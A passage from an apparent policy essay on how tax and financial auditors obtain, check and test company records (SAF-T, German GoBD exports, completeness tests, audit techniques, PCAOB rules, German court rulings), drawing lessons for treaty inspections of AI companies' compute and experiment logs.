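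Scheduled filing suits an inspector who distrusts the host. A Bulgarian company that files its January invoices in early March commits to one version of them before it knows whether anyone will audit it. If it later deletes an invoice, its books will no longer match the filed copy. A Norwegian company can wait until an auditor requests its records, so a dishonest one could alter them before exporting them.

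But every company that files on a schedule has to do the work every month, including those that officials will never audit. The authority also accumulates detailed commercial data about all of them, which it has to encrypt and guard. This second drawback could be far more serious for AI companies, whose records are more valuable to competitors. Filing on request would expose fewer records but would give a company more time to change its records before filing them.

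### What the format saves

There is little evidence that SAF-T saves money. In 2010 the OECD said the format "may" lower companies' costs and make audits more efficient. The Norwegian Tax Administration says automation has made audits more efficient and cases shorter. Neither gives a figure for costs, errors found or extra tax collected.

Companies and their advisers tend to emphasise the work involved. Lourenco, a tax technology director at PwC, wrote that after ten years Portuguese companies still struggled to generate a valid file and make sure its contents matched reality. BNT News' *What do companies need to know?* reported that Bulgarian accountants predicted chaos and twice as much work. DStV complains that new digital duties regularly fail to bring small and medium-sized firms the promised relief. Advisers have an interest in stressing the difficulties, as tax authorities do in stressing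 the savings.

Bulgaria could produce better evidence because it plans to extend the requirement in stages, from about 450 large companies to more than 460,000. Researchers could compare companies just above a size threshold with similar ones just below it, measuring the tax each group declared before and after the change and how many errors auditors found. They would learn less from the largest companies because they have no close equivalents outside the scheme.

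### Describing the host's own tables

For ordinary accounting records, Germany's tax authorities instead worked with software makers and the German distributor of IDEA, their audit program, to develop a standard way of describing data. The audited company exports its tables, with its own column names, in a common format such as CSV (plain text with a separator between columns). It adds a file called index.xml that lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. IDEA uses this file to load everything automatically.

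The Bundesministerium der Finanzen stresses that the standard is voluntary and does not dictate the content, structure or names of companies' data. Sage Intacct's *General Ledger*, the documentation of an accounting program, compares the index to a table of contents. Sage Intacct's *GoBD data export* shows that a company using this program hands over tables with names like "arinvoice" for customer invoices and "gldetail" for ledger entries.

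Suppose the furniture maker's index describes a table called RECHNUNG with a numeric column called RE_NR. IDEA can load the table and sort it by that column, but an official still has to recognise that RE_NR is the invoice number and apply the gap test to it. SAF-T would have defined the invoice number column in advance. But the German export can include columns that a standard's designers didn't think of, and it avoids errors that a company might introduce when converting its data. Conversion can also destroy evidence. The ministry's example is an e-mail saved as a PDF, which loses the header that records how the message arrived.

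The German rules also protect the inspector's computers. The ministry's GoBD circular (BMF 2019) requires that officials be able to load the data without installing anyone else's software, so the authority does not have to run the host's code.

Germany does prescribe the format for some records. Employers must export payroll data with fixed table and column names, and businesses with electronic tills must do the same for their sales data. The finance ministry revised its rules on tills in October 2026 because of a new version of the till format, according to Bischoff Steuerberatung's *BMF* (2026).

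The ministry also wants a prescribed format for general accounting data, but in June 2026 the proposal was still a discussion draft. The rules would take effect on 31 December of the third year after they are promulgated, so at the end of 2029 at the earliest. DStV accepts that standard data could make audits quicker, and it supports the proposed technical standard. Its main objection is that a list of fields can become a duty to collect the information.

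The draft includes fields for, among other things, customers' business identification numbers, which many companies do not record, and quantities and weights, which many bookkeeping systems do not store with each entry. Companies may leave a field empty if their system lacks it or cannot fill it, but DStV thinks it is unclear whether this covers anything beyond technical obstacles. People who design a format for AI companies' experiment logs would also have to decide whether to require more than companies already record. Files limited to existing records may lack what inspectors need, but requiring more would make companies change how they keep records.

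### Testing the file for missing records

A correctly formatted file can still be incomplete. Inspectors can check for missing records in several simple ways, all of which run on their own machines.

A control total is a count or sum that the inspector compares with the file. It should come from somewhere other than the export program, because a program that skips invoices will also leave them out of its count. A sequence test checks for missing or duplicate numbers in a series that should be continuous. Reconciliation compares the sum of the records with the ledger balance. An inspector can also match the records with documents held outside the company, such as by a bank or a customer.

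Suppose the German furniture maker issued 1,000 invoices last year, numbered 5001 to 6000. The file contains 997 of them, worth €2,388,000 before VAT. The sales ledger shows €2,400,000, so the file is €12,000 short.

The official's software sorts the invoice numbers and finds that 5214, 5215 and 5790 are missing. The company then produces these invoices, which are for €3,100, €4,700 and €4,200. They add up to €12,000, which explains the whole difference. The ledger was complete, but the export had left out these three invoices.

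The official should still ask why the export left out the three invoices. If it skipped every invoice in a foreign currency, for example, the files for other years probably have the same fault. German officials can demand a new, complete set of data. If the company had instead said that it cancelled the three invoices before entering them in its books, that would explain the missing invoice numbers but not the €12,000 in the ledger, and the official would have to keep looking.

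No single check can show that a file is complete. Counting records won't reveal a missing invoice if another appears twice, so the software also has to look at each invoice number. A sequence test can miss invoices at the end of a series. If 5999 and 6000 are absent, the remaining numbers run from 5001 to 5998 without a gap. The official would notice only by comparing the file with the ledger or by knowing that the next year's invoices begin at 6001.

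Reconciliation in turn depends on having the individual records. Norway lets companies show totals in the ledger if they list the individual transactions elsewhere and officials can check them against the totals. If the details are in a separate invoicing system, that system counts as part of the accounts, and the company must keep the records available online for three and a half years after the end of the accounting year. But banks and insurers that follow special bookkeeping rules can report certain customer transactions in SAF-T only as totals for each period. The Norwegian authority may then have to agree with them on some other evidence, because officials cannot tell from a total alone whether a transaction is missing.

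### Sales that never entered the books

Suppose the furniture maker also sold some desks for €5,000 in cash and never recorded the sale, so its true sales were €2,405,000. After it corrects the export, the file contains 1,000 invoices with no gaps, worth €2,400,000, and the ledger shows the same amount. The file passes every internal check, and software that tests all 1,000 invoices is no more likely to reveal the cash sale than a clerk who tests ten.

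The table compares this sale with the faulty export and a third case, in which the company deletes the three invoices from both the file and the ledger.

| What happened | Count and sequence | File against ledger | Where the missing sale may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The export skipped three invoices worth €12,000 | 997 invoices, three gaps | File is €12,000 short | The company's own ledger |
| The company deleted the same invoices from the file and the ledger | 997 invoices, three gaps | Both show €2,388,000 | The customers' copies of the invoices |
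| The company never recorded a €5,000 sale | 1,000 invoices, no gaps | Both show €2,400,000 | A bank account, the buyer's records or a carrier's delivery records |

To find the €5,000, the official needs evidence from outside the sales records. The money may have gone into a bank account, or the buyer may have claimed the desks as a business expense. The company may also have bought more timber than its recorded sales and remaining stock can explain, although a careful cheat would hide those purchases too.

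Portugal has built one such check into its tax system. Companies' monthly invoices appear on a government website, where individuals can check the VAT that counts towards a deduction from their income tax. A customer whose invoice is missing has a reason to complain, so the tax authority gets help from people who know the sale took place. The check presumably works less well if the seller offers a cash discount worth more than the deduction.

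Portugal also certifies billing software, and Germany requires electronic tills to have a certified security device that protects the recorded data. These measures make it harder to remove a sale after someone has entered it, but they cannot record a sale that nobody entered.

This limit is especially important for AI inspections. The buyer in a sale often keeps a copy of the invoice, but an experiment on a company's own computers may involve no outside party. Inspectors would then need other traces, such as electricity use or a cloud provider's bills.

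### Why German officials refuse filtered reports

The German authorities reject reports for which the company has already selected the records, because the completeness checks (the count, the sequence test and the reconciliation) don't work on a filtered list. Suppose the furniture maker supplies only its invoices above €5,000. The invoice numbers will have hundreds of gaps, and the sum will be far below the ledger balance. An official cannot tell whether invoice 5790 is missing because it was small or because the company wanted to hide it.

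For the same reason, companies are not allowed to archive only extracts or print files that leave out records they have to keep. Otherwise, a company could filter its data years before an audit and discard the rest.

Checking that records are complete conflicts with the wish to show inspectors as little as possible. If an AI company withheld records of experiments it considered secret, inspectors could not tell a harmless omission from a prohibited project. German practice suggests a partial solution. The ministry lets companies protect personal data and professional secrets by restricting access or by "digital blacking out". If a company blacks out a customer's name but leaves the invoice number and amount visible, most of the completeness checks still work. The same could work for an experiment log if the serial number, date and amount of computing stayed visible, though inspectors would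 need another way to learn what the hidden part contained.

### How a faulty format weakens the books as evidence

A German company's books lose their presumption of correctness if the company does not deliver data in a prescribed format. Officials do not have to show that the figures are wrong. According to BMF's *Änderung des Anwendungserlasses zu § 158 AO* (2024), the finance ministry's instructions to tax offices, the books can also lose this presumption if officials show that the recorded result is unlikely to match what really happened, for instance by comparing it with other figures.

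If the furniture maker delivers its payroll data in the wrong format, officials may be able to estimate the payroll figures, but that alone does not entitle them to estimate its sales. The voluntary index.xml standard is not one of the prescribed formats, so a company does not lose the presumption just because it describes its tables differently.

DStV wants Parliament to abolish the rule on formats. It argues that books can be accurate even if a complicated export fails, and that other exports, receipts or system documentation may prove the figures correct. It cites a 1991 judgment in which Germany's highest tax court held that officials could reject books that were formally in order only if a substantive error was nearly certain. DStV also complains that the law is unclear about whether one missing field is enough to reject the books, and whether a company may correct a faulty first export.

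DStV is right that a wrong country code is almost no evidence of whether a company hid sales. But if a faulty file had no consequences, a company could block the completeness checks by sending unreadable data and blaming its software. The ministry's instructions allow a middle course, because under them tax offices "can" estimate, and the consequences depend on the circumstances of each case. Giving companies a fixed period to repair the export would settle much of the dispute. Officials could then estimate only when a company still fails to deliver a usable file.

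## Running the tests and following up what they flag

Once inspectors have a complete file, they can start looking for errors and fraud. They can test the records, for example by checking whether the furniture maker charged the right VAT on each invoice. They can also test the programs that produce the records, for example by checking whether the billing system would calculate VAT correctly on any invoice. Inspectors can usually test records on their own machines, but to test a program they often need the company to run it, which gives the company a chance to interfere.

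### Queries on the records

Most tests of records are queries, which instruct audit software to select, compare or recalculate entries. The inspector loads the company's file into a program such as ACL or IDEA and runs the query there, so no inspector's code runs on the company's system. *Implementing Generalized Audit Software in the Classroom* (Matherly, Watson and Ivancevich, 2009) describes exercises in which accounting students look for products that cost more than they sell for, supplier invoices above $5,000 and employees who may have received two paychecks.

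An official with the furniture maker's 1,000 invoices might run these queries, along with the search for gaps in the invoice numbers:

- List invoices with the same customer, date and amount. They may show that the company billed one delivery twice, or that a customer bought two identical desks on the same day.
- List invoices with odd dates, such as a Sunday, or a day before the order arrived.
- Recalculate every total. Ten desks at €250 cost €2,500, and 19 percent VAT adds €475, which makes €2,975. If the file shows €2,957, someone has probably swapped two digits.

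Queries can also compare files. ACCA's *Auditing in a computer-based environment (2)* gives the example of an auditor who compares the payroll at the start and end of the year to find everyone who joined or left, and then looks for each person's forms from the personnel department. An invented employee would have no genuine form. This test takes planning, because the company must keep a copy of the payroll from the start of the year.

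An auditor can use a query to prove that two invoices match, but not to learn why. Recalculation comes closest to proving an error, since a sum has only one right answer. But if a clerk recorded eight desks when the company delivered ten, the total for eight desks will be correct, and recalculating it won't reveal the mistake.

Queries can also fail without anyone noticing. If the software reads 3 April as 4 March, a search for late entries may return an empty list, which looks the same as a clean result. The inspector can guard against this by first trying the query on a few records it should flag.

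### Test data and the problem of the copy

To test a program, an auditor can make up transactions and have the company's system process them. ACCA recommends including many deliberate errors, such as supplier codes that do not exist, wages above the permitted limit and invoices that do not add up. The auditor works out beforehand how the program should handle each transaction, then compares this with the actual result. Some of the transactions should be correct, because a program that rejected everything would otherwise pass.

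In this test, the auditor supplies only data, which the company's own code processes on the company's machine. The test can prove that this program handled these cases properly on this occasion. It may miss a fault the auditor did not think to trigger, such as a hidden rule that applies to a single customer.

The auditor also has to choose between testing on the live system and testing on a copy. On the live system, an invented order could corrupt the company's real files or send desks to an address that does not exist. A separate run on copies of the files avoids that danger, but ACCA warns that it gives the auditor less assurance that the company has used its normal production programs.

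This weakness is serious if the company is dishonest. Suppose the furniture maker's billing program leaves every tenth cash sale out of the ledger. The company could keep a second version that records every sale and run that one for the auditor. It would pass the test, and the auditor would learn nothing about the program the company normally uses. An honest company can cause the same problem by accident if it installs a newer version on the test machine.

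The auditor can narrow the gap by comparing the production program with a controlled copy, a check that ACCA lists among companies' own safeguards against unauthorized changes. The auditor can also run last month's real transactions through the test version and see whether it reproduces last month's ledger. If the test version records sales that are missing from the ledger, the company has to explain the difference. This works only if the company has kept the original transactions, and a company that was cheating carefully would have deleted them.

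### Dummy customers in the live system

An integrated test facility lets an auditor use the live system more safely. The company sets up a dummy record, such as a fictitious customer or department, and the auditor enters invented transactions for it. The production program processes them alongside the real ones. The company leaves the dummy record out of its reports and later reverses the entries.

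The company's own code again runs on its own machine, but this time it is the code that handles the company's real business, so the auditor doesn't have to trust that a copy is faithful. The main practical risk is that someone forgets to reverse the test entries and the company reports sales to a fictitious customer.

If a dishonest company's programmers know which customer is the dummy, they can also make the program handle that customer's transactions correctly while still dropping other customers' cash sales. The test is most convincing when few people at the company know which record is false, but somebody there usually has to set it up.

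### Recalculating with the auditor's own program

In parallel simulation, the auditor writes a program that does what the company's program is supposed to do, and runs it on the auditor's own machine using the company's real transactions. The company's program has already processed those transactions in the ordinary course of business, so the company runs nothing specially for the test, and the auditor only has to compare the two sets of results.

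For example, the furniture maker may promise a 2 percent discount to customers who pay within ten days. The auditor writes a short program that applies this rule to all 1,000 invoices and finds that 40 of the recorded discounts don't match its results. The company's program may be wrong, someone may have changed the discounts by hand, or the auditor may have misunderstood the rule. The auditor can find out which only by checking the documents for those 40 invoices.

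Parallel simulation avoids the problem of testing a copy because it examines what the production system recorded. The company can't prepare an honest version of the program for the test, although it can alter the data before handing them over. However, the auditor has to understand the company's rules well enough to write them again independently instead of copying the company's formula. The test also covers only situations that arose during the year, whereas invented transactions can include rare ones.

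### Audit code inside the host's program

An embedded audit module is a piece of the auditor's code built into the company's own application. It is the only technique described here that requires the inspector's code to run inside the host's production system. *Systems Development, Program Changes, and Application Controls*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a module in a sales system that copies each sale of $50,000 or more to an audit file as the system processes it. The auditor can collect the file at any time and choose some of the sales to check. Other modules mark unusual transactions instead of copying them.

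The module captures each transaction as it happens. Like scheduled filing, this gives the auditor an early copy to compare with the ledger.

But the module slows the system down. The auditor can have a switch to turn it off when the load is heavy, but it then misses whatever happens while it is off. Every change to the company's program may also require a change to the module, and a module that has stopped working may record nothing, which looks the same as having nothing to record. A seller who knows the threshold can split a $98,000 sale into two of $49,000 to stay under it. ACCA adds that modules are expensive to set up and that the auditor may need to be involved while the company is still developing its system.

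| Technique | Data | Program | Where it runs | How a dishonest host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Real records | Inspector's | Inspector's machine | Falsify the records consistently |
| Test data on a copy | Invented transactions | Host's, supposedly the production version | Host's machine, in a separate run | Supply an honest version of the program |
| Integrated test facility | Invented transactions for a dummy customer | Host's production version | Host's live system | Make the program recognise the dummy |
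| Parallel simulation | Real transactions | Inspector's, compared with the host's recorded results | Inspector's machine | Alter both the transactions and the results |
| Embedded audit module | Real transactions as they happen | Inspector's code inside the host's program | Host's live system | Stay below the threshold or disable the module |

### The OECD's list of tests

Tax officials can draw on a published inventory of tests instead of inventing new ones for each company. The OECD's *Guidance on Test Procedures for Tax Audit Assurance*, published alongside version 2.0 of SAF-T, contains compliance tests, which check whether a company's controls work, and substantive tests, which check the amounts themselves. At the furniture maker, a compliance test might check whether the system refuses an invoice with no customer number. A substantive test would recalculate the VAT on invoices already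 sent.

An honest company can run the same tests and correct its mistakes before officials arrive, which saves both sides work, but a dishonest one can use the list to check whether its false entries would pass. Officials can keep some of the benefit of surprise by publishing the kinds of test they run but not the thresholds.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Auditors use the word "exception" for a record that a test flags. In a large file, most exceptions are innocent, even if the test is good.

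Suppose a company has 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are fraudulent. A test flags 90 percent of the fraudulent entries and 1 percent of the others. It flags 90 fraudulent entries and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate entries. The inspector gets 10,089 flagged entries, of which 90, or about 0.9 percent, are fraudulent.

Checking all the flags at fifteen minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Checking a random 100 would be much quicker, but there is about a 40 percent chance that the sample would contain no fraud. An inspector who found only innocent explanations in the sample might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the company was honest.

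A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. Suppose it is equally accurate and the inspector applies it only to the flagged entries. It keeps 81 of the 90 frauds and about 100 of the 9,999 honest entries, so 45 percent of the remaining flags are real. In practice, tests often make the same mistakes. One test may flag an unusual but honest Sunday night sale for its date, and the other may flag it for the employee who entered it, because only one person works on Sundays.

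Inspectors can also start with a smaller group of entries in which fraud is more common. If 80 of the 100 frauds were among 20,000 entries that staff typed in by hand at the end of the year, the original test would flag 72 frauds and 199 honest entries, so more than a quarter of the flags would be correct. But the inspector would no longer be looking for the other 20 frauds. This is why auditors spend so much time deciding where the risks are before they run any tests.

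False alarms would do more harm at an AI company. Prohibited experiments would probably be rare among all the jobs in its logs, and an inspector may have to read a secret document to dismiss a flag. Even a seemingly accurate test could therefore expose thousands of legitimate secrets for every few violations it found.

### From an exception to a finding

Suppose the furniture maker's financial auditor looks for sales that the company recorded too early, perhaps to impress its bank. A query finds 30 invoices dated December, worth €90,000 in total, for desks that left the warehouse in January.

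The auditor first asks the sales manager, who says that the customers wanted delivery after the holidays. This may be true, but under American rules an auditor cannot base a conclusion on inquiry alone, so the auditor asks for the orders, the carrier's receipts and the customers' letters. For 22 invoices, worth €64,000, the company produces letters in which customers asked it to hold their finished desks. Such letters can justify recording the sales in December. The company has no such evidence for the other 8 invoices, worth €26,000.

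The company replies that a new clerk entered the wrong date. The auditor now has to find out whether the explanation fits and how far the problem extends, so the search widens to the clerk's other invoices, to the previous December and to desks that customers returned in January. If the same pattern appeared a year before the clerk arrived, the explanation fails. If it holds up, the auditor concludes that the company recorded €26,000 of sales in the wrong year and that its system wrongly lets staff send invoices before the goods leave. The first is an error in the accounts and the second a weakness in the company's controls. (A tax official might not mind, as the company would be paying its tax early.)

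American rules now describe part of this process in more detail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, found in its inspections that some auditors had not properly evaluated the items their software flagged. It responded with *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures that Involve Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024). The SEC, the US securities regulator, approved the changes in August 2024. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies will first be affected in their 2026 audit.

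When auditors test individual items and pick some out for investigation, the amended rules require them to determine whether those items, separately or together, show an error in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls. Accounting firms had asked whether they must investigate every flagged item or could take a sample. The PCAOB declined to prescribe either, but it allows auditors to group items with a common cause. For example, if thousands of payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved, the auditor may be able to deal with them together. Unrelated items may not be suitable to group.

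This flexibility is understandable, since nobody could investigate 10,089 entries one by one. But grouping also lets a dishonest company hide a false entry among many similar innocent ones. The auditor should at least check that the proposed explanation accounts for the exact amount of each difference, and software can run that check on the whole group.

The auditor must also keep a record detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the case to follow the work and see how it led to the conclusion. This record makes it harder to dismiss awkward exceptions without giving a reason.

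### When a test flags nothing

Some firms wanted the PCAOB to say whether a test of every transaction is enough if it finds no exceptions. The board refused, because the answer depends on the circumstances. It gave the example of software that matches the quantities a company invoiced with those it shipped. Both sets of figures come from the company, and a company that can invent a sale can usually invent a shipping record too. The auditor may therefore still need to look at a sample of outside evidence, such as customers' purchase orders and payments.

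Outside evidence often reaches the auditor through the company too. A bank may send the company an electronic statement, which the company stores and later passes on. The amended rules require the auditor to find out how the company received and handled such information. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls would have prevented changes.

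In *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the PCAOB relaxed this requirement before it took effect. It will not penalize an auditor for skipping the separate test if the auditor concludes there is no more than a remote possibility that the company changed the information enough to make it unreliable. This saves work at ordinary companies, but an auditor whom a company has deceived is likely to think the possibility remote. Inspectors who expect some hosts to cheat should probably keep the test.

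### Errors too small to matter

Not every confirmed error changes an auditor's opinion. An investor won't care whether the furniture maker earned €200,000 or €199,950, and finding every such error would cost far more than it was worth. Auditors therefore set a materiality threshold, often starting from a rule of thumb such as 5 percent of profit before tax, which for the furniture maker would be €10,000. If the eight desk sales it recorded too early cost €15,000 to fulfil, they raised its profit by €11,000, which is just enough to be material.

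Small errors can add up, so auditors have to consider them together as well as individually. Six errors of €2,000 that all increase profit would also exceed the threshold. A small amount can also matter because of what it reveals. A €500 bribe hardly affects the accounts, but it may give auditors reason to doubt the managers who prepared them.

Materiality also determines how much an auditor must do about untested records. If an auditor examines only invoices above €5,000, for example, the PCAOB's rules require the auditor to decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that the smaller invoices contain an error that would be material on its own or together with others. If there is, the auditor must test the smaller invoices too.

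A treaty inspector could not adopt this idea unchanged. The €5,000 cash sale that the furniture maker never recorded would fall below its auditor's threshold, although the company would still owe tax on it. Likewise, a prohibited experiment might use a tiny share of an AI company's computing power and still produce an important result. The parties to an agreement could exempt experiments below some size, but they would have to base the limit on what such experiments can achieve. If they set it as a percentage of each company's total computing power, the largest companies could do the most prohibited research.

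### How a time-series comparison works

Tax officials who find no missing invoices may still have statistical reasons to think that a company has understated its sales. Courts have had to decide how much weight to give such evidence, and German judges have considered this in detail, mostly in cases about restaurants and other businesses that take a lot of cash.

Tax authorities have good reason to want quick statistical tests. *Handbuch für die Summarische Risikoprüfung (SRP)* (Wähnert, 2024), a manual by a tax auditor in Kiel, cites figures showing that German officials audited 0.8 percent of the smallest businesses, 2.4 percent of small ones and 4.8 percent of medium-sized ones in 2022. Some businesses also use "zappers", programs that delete sales from their records.

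One popular test is the time-series comparison. An official works out a restaurant's markup for each week, which is gross profit as a percentage of the cost of the goods used. MBP's *Darf der Betriebsprüfer auf Grundlage eines Zeitreihenvergleichs schätzen?* (2016), an article for tax advisers, gives the example of a week with sales of €6,000 and goods costing €2,400, which makes the gross profit €3,600 and the markup 150 percent. The official then averages the markup over every run of ten consecutive weeks, takes the highest average and applies it to the goods used in the whole year. The calculation runs on the official's machine with the company's data.

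The reasoning is that a restaurant that hides some of its sales may do so unevenly, so the markup in its best ten weeks is closest to the true one. But an honest restaurant's best ten weeks will also normally be above its average for the year. Suppose a restaurant used goods worth €120,000, recorded every sale and had an average markup of 150 percent. Its true sales were €300,000. If its best ten weeks averaged 170 percent, the method gives sales of €324,000, and the restaurant appears to have hidden €24,000 in sales it never made.

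The data can also mislead. Officials often know what a restaurant bought each week but not what it used. If it buys wine once a month, its markup will seem very low that week and very high for the next three. Haufe, a German legal publisher, reports a ruling that if a business doesn't buy every week, officials cannot use results that treat its purchases as the goods it used.

### The limits set by Germany's highest tax court

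On 25 March 2015, Germany's Federal Fiscal Court, the Bundesfinanzhof (BFH), ruled in case X R 20/13 that officials can use this method only if the relation between sales and purchases stays largely constant through the year. Even then, according to MBP, the weight of the result depends on what else is wrong with the books.

| What officials have already established | What the time-series comparison can add |
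|---|---|
| The books are formally in order | It cannot by itself prove that the figures are wrong |
| The books have formal defects, but nobody has shown that the figures are wrong | Officials must first try methods that use the company's own circumstances. If no better method is available, the result is at most a guide for an estimate |
| The books have formal defects and other evidence shows that the figures are wrong | Officials can use the result to set the amount, unless a more accurate method suggests itself |

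MBP applies these rules to an imaginary pub near Bayern Munich's stadium. The landlord gives a 20 percent discount during home games and 30 percent for three hours after a win, so the markup falls whenever the team does well. The ten weeks with the highest average markup would probably fall in the summer break, and officials would wrongly apply that average to the football season. If the landlord's books are in order, the comparison alone cannot count against them, and in any case the landlord has a good explanation in the discounts.

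The ruling went partly in the authorities' favour. The court held that if a business uses a programmable till and cannot produce the till's manual and programming records, that is normally enough to justify an estimate. The judges recognised that manipulation software gives some taxpayers a technical advantage and said that tax audits may and must respond with new methods.

Wähnert argues that courts trust the older methods too much. An official calculating how much a pub should have earned from its purchases needs to know its prices, its special offers and how much food it threw away. Businesses do not have to record all of this, so the result looks exact but depends on guesses. Wähnert also says that the court assessed a crude version of the comparison and that other versions are less easily distorted. One example plots an ice cream parlour's weekly takeaway sales against a weather index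 (three times the hours of sunshine plus the average temperature). Around the 37th week of the year there were two weeks of good weather, but recorded sales did not rise.

Wähnert is right that the older methods are uncertain too, and the ice cream example uses outside data that the owner cannot alter. Even so, an odd result may have an innocent cause, such as a broken freezer or staff holidays. A calculation from the owner's prices and purchases rests on specific assumptions, which the owner can dispute one at a time. A graph that merely looks wrong is much harder to answer. Wähnert's procedure partly deals with this by letting officials correct the graph when the owner offers an explanation, but it then helps officials ask good questions more than it provides proof.

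### Suspicious digits

German courts have treated digit tests in much the same way. People who invent figures tend to prefer some digits to others, whereas the last digits of genuine takings are often spread evenly. If they are, each digit should come last in about 100 of 1,000 daily totals. For each digit, the software squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. It then adds the ten results to get the chi-square statistic.

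If 7 appears 140 times, 0 appears 60 times and every other digit exactly 100 times, the 7s and the 0s contribute 16 each and the total is 32. By chance alone, the total would exceed about 17 in only 5 percent of cases, so this business looks suspicious. But officials using that threshold would flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest businesses they tested. Unusual last digits can also have an innocent cause, such as a kiosk charging €2.50 for everything.

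A court in Rhineland-Palatinate ruled in 2011 that an abnormal chi-square result does not justify an estimate if the books have no other defects, according to IWW, a publisher for tax advisers. A court in Münster had accepted in 2003 that the test could strengthen an existing suspicion based on badly kept cash records. Austrian case law published by JUSLINE likewise requires other support for statistical anomalies, such as a calculation of whether the owner spent more than the declared income allowed.

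These rulings are consistent with the statistics of false alarms. A flag from a test run on every business is weak evidence of fraud, but it is stronger if officials already have a separate reason to suspect the business, because fraud is more common among such businesses.

### A discotheque in Hamburg

A long dispute over a discotheque, described in the BFH's *Urteil vom 18. Juni 2025, X R 19/21* (2025), shows how hard it can be to turn an exception into a finding that a court will uphold. The owner used up to five open cash drawers and wrote the evening's takings on slips of paper. Because there were no records of individual sales, a tax auditor compared the drinks the club had bought from January to May 2013 with the prices on its menu. The declared sales were only 42.61 percent of what the auditor thought possible.

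The owner replied that staff had spilled drinks, drunk some themselves and given others away, but the owner had no documents to show how many. The auditor allowed 10 percent for these losses and estimated the rest, which implied a markup of 554.8 percent. The tax court in Hamburg agreed that the defective cash records justified an estimate, but it rejected the auditor's calculation because the auditor had ignored the club's actual cocktail recipes and its cut-price "jumbo" cocktails.

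The court chose a markup of 300 percent instead. It relied partly on the finance ministry's published benchmarks for restaurants and pubs, and partly on an internal tax office report about discotheques. The BFH overturned this judgment in 2020 because the owner had been unable to see what the report said. The Hamburg court then shared the report, reached the same figure and cited only the published benchmarks.

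In June 2025, the BFH overturned that judgment as well. It said that officials and courts can choose how to estimate, but should prefer the most accurate available method and must explain their reasoning. A calculation from a company's own purchases is usually more reliable than a comparison with other companies. The Hamburg court could have asked the owner for the recipes or made a deduction for the jumbo cocktails before giving up on the auditor's calculation. It had also failed to explain why a discotheque, where customers pay to enter and need not drink, should have the same markup as a pub. The internal report had itself warned that pub benchmarks did not apply to discotheques.

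The BFH also seriously doubted that the benchmarks, in their current form, are suitable for such comparisons at all. The ministry had defended them as based on a recognised statistical method that drew on about 5,000 audits a year. But it conceded that the method requires random samples, and the owner argued that tax offices do not choose whom to audit at random. The case went back to Hamburg for a third hearing, more than eleven years after the end of the earlier of the two disputed tax years.

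The ruling also allows the authorities to use comparison data from databases that the public cannot see, but a court may have to ask how they compiled the figures. If tax secrecy prevents them from answering, the figures count for less as evidence. Treaty inspectors could have the same difficulty if they compared one AI company's logs with its competitors' logs, for instance to decide whether a supposedly permitted project used a suspicious amount of computing. They could use the comparison to choose which projects to examine, but a finding of violation would need evidence that the accused company could see and respond to.

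## Making the software trustworthy to both sides

An inspector's tests are useful only if both sides trust the software, and each side has its own reason to distrust it.

The host, here the furniture maker, fears that the inspector's code could corrupt its orders, slow its ERP system on a busy day or copy more than the inspection needs. An inspector can also collect too much without running any code. E3 Magazine describes how SAP, which makes ERP software, checks whether its customers hold enough licences. SAP now asks for much more than usage figures, including tables of what each user has permission to do. It may have a good reason, since a user's permissions can affect which licence the user needs, but a customer may still be uneasy about handing over details of its internal permissions to settle a question about licences.

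The inspector fears that results from the host's computer may be false. Suppose an official's program searches the furniture maker's deliveries for any without an invoice and reports none. The company may have invoiced every delivery, but it may also have given the program a doctored table, or changed the answer to zero after the program found twelve. The official would see the same result in all three cases.

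Most remedies help one side more than the other.

| Remedy | Host's fear of the inspector's code | Inspector's fear of the host's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the inspector's code off the host's system | Removes it | Makes it worse if the host's software does the analysis instead |
| Accounts that cannot write | Prevents damage, but not slowdown or copying | No help |
| Scripts the host can read first | Helps against damage, slowdown and copying if the script is short | No help, and warns the host about the test |
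| Widely used commercial tools | Some help, because the host can test the same program | Some help, because officials can repeat the analysis elsewhere |
| Repeating the analysis on a separate machine | No help, and the host has to release some data | Exposes altered results, but not false records |
| Logs neither side can alter | Shows afterwards what the inspector read | Exposes later changes, but not entries that were false from the start |

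### Keeping the inspector's code off the host's system

German officials with direct access may use only the hardware and software the company already has. This exposes the company to about the same technical risk as giving a new employee a restricted login. Handing over data protects the authority's computers in a similar way, so in both cases each side's computers run only programs that side chose.

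The official at the company's terminal then has to rely on the company's programs. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen tries to make this safer with a requirement it calls program identity. For as long as a company has to keep its records, it must be able to show that its documentation describes the system it used, including the program versions. It also has to keep a history of changes. If the furniture maker's discount errors begin in June, an official can check whether the company installed a new version of its billing program that month.

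This helps officials trace honest mistakes, but a company that secretly runs a second version can leave it out of the history. The penalty for poor documentation is also mild. Officials cannot reject a company's books for that alone if they can still follow and check the records, which is reasonable for a small firm with untidy paperwork.

### Accounts that cannot write

The German rules leave it to the company to make an official's login read-only. This seems right, since the company knows the system best and would suffer most from any damage.

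Someone with a read-only account can still copy any record they can read, and can still slow the system down. Suppose a script on the furniture maker's system compares each of 1,000,000 deliveries with each of 1,000,000 invoices. That makes a trillion comparisons, which could occupy the system for almost 28 hours at ten million a second. If the invoices are sorted by delivery number, the computer can find each match in about 20 steps, and the whole search takes about two seconds. A read-only account would permit both scripts, because neither changes any records.

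The host can limit how long each script runs or have the inspector work at night. It can also provide a duplicate of the database so that the scripts don't run on the live system. But the inspector then has to ask whether the duplicate matches the original, as when running test data on a copy of a billing program.

### Letting the host read the script

A host may also want to read the inspector's script before it runs. A search for uninvoiced deliveries can be very short:

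```sql
SELECT delivery_no, delivery_date
FROM deliveries
WHERE invoice_no IS NULL;
```

The first line lists the two columns the script will return, the second names the table, and the third selects deliveries with no invoice number. A database specialist can see at once that the script changes no data and leaves customers' names and prices out of the result. If the first line had an asterisk instead, which means every column, the company could ask why the official needed them all.

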